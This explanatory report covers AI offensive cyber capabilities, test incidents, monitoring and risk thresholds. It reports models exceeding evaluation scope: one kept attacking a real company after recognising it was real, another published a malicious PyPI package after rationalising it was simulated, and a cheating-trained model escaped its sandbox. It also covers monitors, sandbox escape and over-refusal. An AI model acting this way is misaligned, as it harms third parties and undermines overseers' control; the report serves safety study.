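Even a rare failure matters when testers do thousands of runs. If every run had a 1 in 23,500 chance of going wrong, 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of at least one failure. The true chance depends on which scenarios are run, since four of the six runs that went wrong came from a single scenario.

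### How the three models reacted

| Model | Runs | What it got into | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the target was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A security company's scanner, then more of that company's systems | Considered the possibility, then argued itself out of it |
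| Internal research model | 1 | One company's web application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When it had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and in two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

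Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for part of the exercise too. AISI later found the same bad argument about the date in its follow-up study of this model.

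The internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped after identifying the machine as part of a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that even this model went further than it should have.

The model that stopped was the newest of the three, and the one that knowingly continued was the oldest. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The models faced different scenarios with different clues, and two of them had only one run each. The review also counted only cases in which a model broke in, so the six runs would not include one in which an older model noticed that it was on the real internet and stopped in time. AISI's later simulations are better evidence because every model faced the same scenarios.

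### How much of the blame belongs to the models

Anthropic's explanation changed within a month. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had wrong information about their environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blames poor operational security but adds two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task).

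The later explanation fits the evidence better. The false statement about internet access can explain why the models started attacking real systems, but it can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real.

Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed to these incidents, because some training tasks reward a model for cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents.

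### Weak targets and an unlucky name

The models got into real companies using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, so these break-ins don't prove advanced skill. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the website in the Opus 4.7 case lacked several common protections and was therefore easy for most leading models to exploit. The ExploitGym and Zero Energy results are much stronger evidence of what models can do.

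Irregular also says that the incident shows nothing notable about the behaviour of any particular model. This goes too far, because weak security explains why the attack succeeded but not why the model attacked a company outside the exercise. Irregular works for the AI companies whose models were involved, but its view has some support. The same scenario led models from several of its customers to attack the same website, so the problem was not specific to Claude.

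The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that the names it invents don't belong to anyone, but this website was obscure and the check missed it. The instructions gave the agent the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated version. In the great majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation.

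The exceptions were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A name that was safe when a test was written can also become unsafe if someone later registers it as a website. Irregular now plans to recheck its scenarios before each run.

### What testers changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had resumed both by the end of August. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests.

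Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. The agent's instructions must state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope and which are not. They should also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that the agent has no access. If such a claim is false, the agent may conclude that the internet it has found is simulated. An order still applies if the machine is misconfigured.

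Written limits help, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes ignored one in AISI's simulations. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

Under Anthropic's rules, the test environment now connects only to the model by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs wider internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other tests and is now adding them to its cyber ranges.

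Both organisations also want testers to check that each task can be solved. An agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish, which is how two of Anthropic's three incidents began. AISI's faulty prompt had a similar effect in July.

Anthropic also asks outside testers to have the model try to break out of the test environment before the real evaluation begins. They should do this offline, under close supervision, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. Ideally this goes on for a long time, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs and a rare escape might not show up in a few attempts. That may be difficult. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a new model, so unless developers allow more time, the new checks will leave less of it for the tests themselves.

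### Watching the tests as they run

AISI took three days to notice its incident, and Anthropic found the earliest of its cases months after it happened. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to AISI's report by warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

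Anthropic has built an automated monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must run a similar monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise.

Monitoring a cyber test is unusually difficult because the agent is supposed to attack things. Irregular says most existing tools also flag the permitted attacks. Suppose a monitor catches every out-of-scope run but also flags 1% of the others. If 1 run in 10,000 goes out of scope, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

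If the monitor ends the runs it flags, the tester loses only 1% of runs. False alarms are more of a problem if a person has to review every alert, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that this had happened with its training tasks, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives and left flawed tasks in use.

Monitoring may also become less effective as models change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. A monitor is therefore better used alongside a sealed environment than in place of one.

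### Realism against containment

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Without that access, a test may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker, and the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. AISI had allowed internet access in July for much the same reason.

A mistake with an open test mostly harms other people. The three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not agreed to take part. A tester who underestimates a model can correct the error in a later test, but nobody can undo the exposure of a company's data. This is a good argument for keeping tests offline unless there is a specific reason not to.

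Cutting off internet access makes some tests less realistic than others. ExploitGym gives the agent the program and a description of the flaw, so the agent hardly needs the internet. A test of a whole attack, including research on the target, loses much more realism. Testers can limit this loss by allowing only approved sites, as CAISI does, but the Mythos 5 incident shows that they also have to control what an agent does on those sites. For example, an agent that needs to install software from a public registry rarely needs permission to publish there.

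Realism can also make it harder for a well-behaved model to determine when to stop. Test networks often imitate real companies in detail, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the model has left the exercise, as Anthropic points out. A list of permitted targets largely avoids this problem, because the model can check the list instead of assessing whether a target is real.

Fully simulated tests are safe for outsiders, but models may detect the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's tests. That makes it harder to know how the models would behave towards real people.

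Sealed environments can fail too, because the software that isolates an agent may have flaws. In March 2026, months before these incidents became public, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may change as models improve.

### Independent reviews

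METR published its investigation of the OpenAI incident in August 2026. Anthropic and AISI both said they planned to have METR review theirs. Anthropic discussed giving METR all the transcripts and some access to the models, while AISI was still settling the scope with METR in August.

Until those reviews come out, the public has to rely mainly on organisations with a stake in the findings. AISI has investigated its own incident in detail, and Anthropic has assessed how its model behaved in it. Outsiders can check less about Anthropic's three incidents. In July the company promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, from the run with the malicious package, and withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations. Those transcripts would help METR judge whether Anthropic has described the models' reasoning fairly, but they would not show how widespread the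 problem was, because other companies' models also ran Irregular's faulty scenario.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union's AI Act requires AI developers to be transparent and reduce risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as the first test of that power.

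The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

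On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. If it finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

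The main legal question is whether the Act, which exempts research, covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal technical standards, rather than impose requirements on them.

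## Who could use these abilities, and who already does

Most of the hacking scores reported so far come from tests with safeguards off, using versions of the models that most people can't get. An attack also needs a person who wants to do harm and can direct the agent. So although GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts on Zero Energy, very few people may be able to do anything similar. How many could depends on how much skill the agent still requires from its user, and on who can get a capable model without filters.

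### How much skill the user needs

The best evidence on skill comes from the two RAND studies mentioned at the start, which used the same challenges. AISI commissioned the first, a randomised trial with 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots, and the other half worked without AI. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws, and included three complete attack chains.

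On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, even with eight hours. The team calls its estimates of how much AI helped generally insignificant, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If half the participants were novices and all of them tried the easiest chain, there were about 39 in each group, and the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 22 points either way.

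Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, so AI may mainly have helped them get started. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the AI users got at least one refusal, and a fifth of all AI users needed three or more follow-ups.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the challenges to Claude Code, a publicly available coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with hung processes. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

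The change from chatbot to agent probably explains a good part of the difference. Someone using a chatbot has to run each command, notice what went wrong and decide what to report back, and a novice can fail at any of these steps. An agent does all this itself. But RAND did not run the 2025 models as agents, so we can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from the newer models.

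The retest has other limits. The researchers already knew the challenges, which may have helped them recognize when to step in. Nobody was trying to detect or stop the agent. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low for a fresh attack. RAND also treats this as a warning, because an agent might build on an earlier attack in the same way if a company doesn't fully clean up its network.

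Results from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box seem to conflict with RAND's findings. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not, working on 36 capture-the-flag challenges over three days. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without it, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. If teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, the two groups may have differed in other ways. The results also predate March 2026, so many teams may have used weaker models than RAND's retest did.

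Both findings can be true. An expert can tell when an agent is wasting time and redirect it, which helps a lot in a race against other teams. A novice can't, but the newer agents rarely needed redirecting on the RAND challenges. RAND's conclusion that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now" is reasonable for simple, unwatched targets, but neither study supports it for well-defended ones.

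### Filters, bans and vetted users

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can control how people use it by training it to refuse harmful requests and by filtering requests and answers. These measures also obstruct legitimate work. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tested 31 configurations, each a model at one level of reasoning effort, on 100 practice websites and web services. It left 11 configurations unranked because refusals stopped each of them on more than 10 targets. A security team testing its own website could run into the same refusals.

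Monitoring a customer's account over time can reveal an attack that no single request would. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. That number doesn't include accounts Anthropic failed to detect. Criminals can also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, which makes it harder for a developer to know who is using its model.

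Vetted access limits the most capable models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, to approved users. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper on civilians' role in cyber operations, describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave major software firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that in June the US government also restricted access, using export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos.

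All these safeguards can fail, and attackers have used closed models in real break-ins.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most of these controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with the hardware and some skill can then run a copy where the developer can't monitor it, ban the user or withdraw the model. They can often also remove the training that makes the model refuse requests.

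AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how long open-weight models take to match the cyber skill of closed models. AISI took an open-weight model's score, found the closed models that had scored about the same, and compared release dates. The tests consisted of 70 single tasks, with five attempts at each, and AISI's cyber ranges. In similar internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

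The table adds two newer estimates, from AISI in December and from Epoch AI.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, single tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, single tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
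| AISI, newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

The gap was larger on ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation for open-weight models in general, attributing their deficit more to poor reliability and efficiency over long operations than to gaps in basic security knowledge. That would fit how small differences in reliability per step compound over a long attack. AISI has far fewer ranges than single tasks, so it treats the range comparison as weaker evidence.

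A model only a few months behind the leaders can be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February, but by the time it came out in June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest improvements AISI had ever recorded. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models. In a joint assessment by CAISI (2026) and AISI, it averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models succeeded in 20 on average.

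Open-weight models had caught up with some of that jump by the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi, whose weights came out in November, with Mythos 5, a frontier closed model from June. On a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These numbers are too small to show which model is better or that the two are equally good, but Kimi did complete the attacks. It refused none of AISI's tasks, and each success cost about $42.

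Neither model broke into Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every run in November. If the gap of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between March and June 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives Epoch AI's somewhat longer estimate. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks and ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as AISI's ranges.

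Price matters to attackers as well. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On BB Arena, Claude Opus 5 ranked first, solving 22 of the 100 targets at $41.97 per success, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 at $1.59 per success. The ranking leaves out some of the strongest closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up. But someone looking for ordinary website flaws may pay far more for a closed model and get little extra from it.

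### Attacks with a record of what the AI did

Investigators usually see an attack from the victim's side. They may find traces of a known tool or notice that the intruder worked unusually fast, but they rarely see the attacker's instructions or how often the attacker had to step in to help the agent. The developer of a closed model can look up its customers' sessions, but when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the only record may be on the attacker's machine.

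In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign that September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, says the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into some of them. It also says Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently.

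That percentage is good evidence of automation, but poor evidence that AI let the attackers do more than they otherwise could. If people made only a few decisions, such as which organisations to attack, those decisions could still have mattered more than hundreds of routine steps. It's also unclear how many of the 30 organisations a state-backed group could have attacked without AI. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed that the attack was as unprecedented as Anthropic had claimed. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic holds the session records. Anthropic also benefits if its model looks capable and its monitoring looks effective.

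Anthropic later compared the campaign with other cases of misuse. The attackers had used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, and many medium-risk attackers had used about as many. Anthropic still gave the case its maximum risk score because it judged that the danger came from how much the model did without human help. This supports the view that AI changed how the attack was run more than which techniques it used.

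Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes over 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server where an attacker had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude researched the targets' exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data. The attacker got past most of the agents' safeguards. According to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used vague low skill prompts in Claude and Codex*, the researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that the attacker seemed to lack.

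This is the best real-world support for RAND's conclusion about novices, because the attacker had little skill and the companies had not agreed to be targets. But it is only one case, and an unusual one, since a more careful attacker might not have left the records where others could find them. OALABS found no evidence that the attacker made money from the stolen data. Profiting from a break-in takes different skills from carrying it out, and the agent may have helped only with the break-in.

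Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts is broader but less detailed. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by developing malware. Over the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside breached networks rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Criminals may have moved their phishing work to models with weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have become better at catching other kinds of misuse. The fall therefore doesn't show that criminals were losing interest in AI-written phishing, which field experiments have produced for a few cents per email.

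Some evidence suggests that attackers do choose models this way. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *AI is assisting cyberattacks* cites an August Bloomberg report in which Taiwanese researchers said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers mostly use DeepSeek. DeepSeek is less capable than the leading American models but cheaper and less likely to refuse. The hackers could reportedly launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Most of this activity would not appear in American developers' records.

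### The rise in autumn 2026

Most of the attacks reported since September involve what officials call agentic offensive frameworks, which are scaffolds built for attacks, often on many targets at once. Many of these frameworks began as tools for authorised testing. Martin reported that in November the NCSC attributed the spread of such attacks largely to frameworks that anyone can get, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

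The best-known framework is ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A search of web records from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and authorised testers rather than attackers.

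On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the warning did not identify the victims or attackers, or announce any arrests. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these AI frameworks, but did not give a number or separate attempts from break-ins.

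Reports from security companies are more specific. The Hacker News describes two campaigns that used ARTEX:

- Microsoft said that a group aligned with the Chinese state tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts, as part of a supply-chain attack through the software company ConnectWise. In several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to having privileged access in under three hours.
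- CrowdStrike said that another China-based group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and got far enough to plant malware at nine of them, or fewer than 5%.

People still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns documented so far. The two companies' figures show how widely and quickly these groups could work, but include no comparison with the same groups working without AI.

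The official warnings also don't establish how much the total number of attacks has grown. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be correct, because some attackers may have switched to AI tools, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total.

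Fraud figures are uncertain for a similar reason. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI confirmed AI's involvement in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams in 2025, or about 7%. Businesses lost over $30 million more to scams that used AI-generated emails and cloned voices to impersonate colleagues or suppliers. The FBI says the true amounts could be higher, since victims often can't tell that AI was involved. But the 7% share could also be small because most scams still don't need AI.

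### Familiar attacks at higher speed

The title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) fairly describes most of the attacks on record. CISA likewise found attackers using the same tactics against the same flaws, but faster and against more organisations at once. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals.

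The NCSC also says that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. This is believable because the agents mostly exploit basic mistakes, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two programs. An agent can find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but it cannot use a cancelled key. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter.

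This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, officials can describe only the attacks they know about. They are much more likely to learn of a noisy agent using a known flaw than a quiet one using a zero-day, and tests have shown that the strongest models can find zero-days. Second, preventable attacks still succeed against anyone who hasn't taken the precautions. Even if precautions stop 99% of attempts, ten times as many will get through if cheap agents let criminals make ten times as many attempts.

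Whether an agent's abilities are "nothing new" also depends on who is attacking. The NCSC's baseline is what a typical attacker could already do, and an agent mainly saves that attacker time. The attacker in the OALABS case, however, seems to have lacked the skills to do the work alone, and the age of the techniques made little difference to the 14 companies.

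## Turning test results into a judgement of risk

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add. Estimating that from test scores takes several steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

| Step | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Benchmarks and cyber ranges | Harder tests, since the newest models are near the maximum on many of these |
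| Ability on real targets | Zero-days in current software, success on Zero Energy | Tests on networks with an active security team |
| Uplift over existing tools | RAND's trial with chatbots and its retest with agents | A trial in which people use current agents |
| Users with access and intent | Banned accounts, studies of how far open-weight models trail | A count of attackers using models that nobody monitors |
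| Success against defences | Incident reports, phishing experiments | Failed attacks, and break-ins that nobody noticed |
| Harm | Fraud losses reported to the FBI | Losses that would not have happened without AI |

Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks in a test of known website flaws. On real websites it might succeed 30% of the time, because many owners have installed the fixes. If free scanning tools already get into 25% of those websites, the model adds 5 percentage points for anyone who can use the tools. For someone who can't, it may add all 30 points, so the effect depends on who gets the model and what they want to do with it. Some break-ins will also earn the attacker nothing.

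There is less evidence towards the bottom of the table, because testers can rerun a benchmark whenever they like but have to wait for victims to report losses. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to infer risk from test performance among the questions its members have not settled.

### A simple model of added harm

The harm from a type of attack is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it:

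added harm = (A₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (A₀ × p₀ × h₀)

A is the number of attempts, p is the success rate and h is the harm per success. A 1 marks values for the world with AI, and a 0 marks values for the world without it. The table applies the formula to a gang that sends scam emails. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Emails | Success rate | Loss per victim | Total loss | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
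| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 | – |
| AI writes better emails | 1,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| AI writes more emails, but worse ones | 20,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 |

In the last case each email works half as well as before, but losses rise tenfold because the gang sends 20 times as many. Similarly, the AI's emails in the German university experiment worked less well than the researcher's but were far cheaper.

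Skill matters more when there are few targets. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year on a country's power companies, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and each success causes $500 million in damage. The expected harm is $5 million a year. Doubling the number of attempts would add another $5 million, while raising the success rate to 5% would add $245 million.

The number of attempts and the success rate can also rise together. Meserole told Congress that small operators in sectors such as water and healthcare may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past. If AI makes attacks cheap enough, criminals will also try these targets, many of which have weak defences.

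The model leaves out people's reactions. If everyone received 20 times as many scam emails, they would probably become more suspicious, and email providers would improve their filters. Some of the criminals using AI would also have switched from other crimes, so not all the harm they did would be additional.

The formula above compares a world with AI to one without it, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know how much that model adds to the tools people already have. It may add very little if a similar open-weight model is available. However, if every developer makes this comparison, each release can look harmless while total harm keeps growing. For example, ten releases that each raise harm by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1^10).

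Errors in the three factors also multiply. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

### Published risk models

The non-profit SaferAI published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The team based these estimates on experts' judgements of what a given score on Cybench or BountyBench would imply for each factor. Readers who disagree with a result can see which estimate they would change. But the link from score to risk still depends on expert judgement, and Cybench scores no longer distinguish the leading AI models.

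Google DeepMind's 2025 framework addresses the narrower question of where in an attack AI would help an attacker most. The researchers studied more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks, identified seven typical attack sequences, and looked for the stages that hold attackers back because they take a lot of time or skill. If researching a target takes an hour and writing the exploit takes two months, a model that can only write the exploit, but does so in a day, helps the attacker far more than one that automates only the research.

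### How developers set thresholds

Most developers set thresholds at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, rather than estimating harm directly. These thresholds appear in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds. Compute thresholds depend on how much computing power went into training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk thresholds use the likelihood or severity of harm, which is directly relevant but hard to estimate. Outcome thresholds describe a particular disaster and how far the model would contribute to it. Capability thresholds describe what the model can do, and are the most common for cyber risk because they balance relevance with ease of measurement.

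The table summarises four companies' cyber thresholds from the Forum's comparison.

| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Google | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; or widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
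| OpenAI (High) | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |

Companies revise these rules, so the Forum's table may not contain Anthropic's and Google's latest wording. In the table's wording, Google's threshold is closer to the simple model above, because "additional expected harm" depends on how many people would attack and how often they would succeed. That makes it more relevant but harder to apply, since no test measures it. Testers can check Anthropic's threshold more directly. The Linux exploits in which Claude Mythos Preview combined several flaws seem to fit that threshold's description, but whether they "significantly" enhance attacks is a matter of judgement.

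Of the six members' thresholds, only Meta's and Microsoft's mention fraud or phishing. The others are mainly about sophisticated or high-impact attacks, so they could fail to cover a model that increases harm by making ordinary scams cheaper.

The three leading American developers now restrict access in similar ways. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that in September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. A week later, Anthropic reorganised its programme for vetted users into three tiers.

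### Why OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical

Critical is the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

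OpenAI first applied the rating to GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it. It gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November.

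The most relevant tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) involved a widely used browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code, standard tools and a goal, but no hints about where to look. The model could run up to 64 sub-agents at once.

After 29 hours, the model had an exploit that could run code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts found that their version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, the model found several zero-days and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. These results go further than ExploitGym's V8 tasks, which leave out the browser's sandbox and give the agent the flaw.

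The benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks memorisation may have inflated the result. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from its training data and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built new tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. In another new test, of software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own agents, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

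The system card also helps to interpret GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% on ExploitGym. In Astra's tests, a judge confirmed that each exploit used the intended flaw. If OpenAI graded GPT-6 Cyber the same way, which seems likely, the model solved about 69–81% of the tasks thought to be solvable, and the lower estimates given earlier don't apply.

Some evidence points the other way. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, and Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber did no better. One browser and one operating system also may not count as "many" systems. The judgement is difficult partly because "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and the Forum notes that there is little consensus even on best practice in security.

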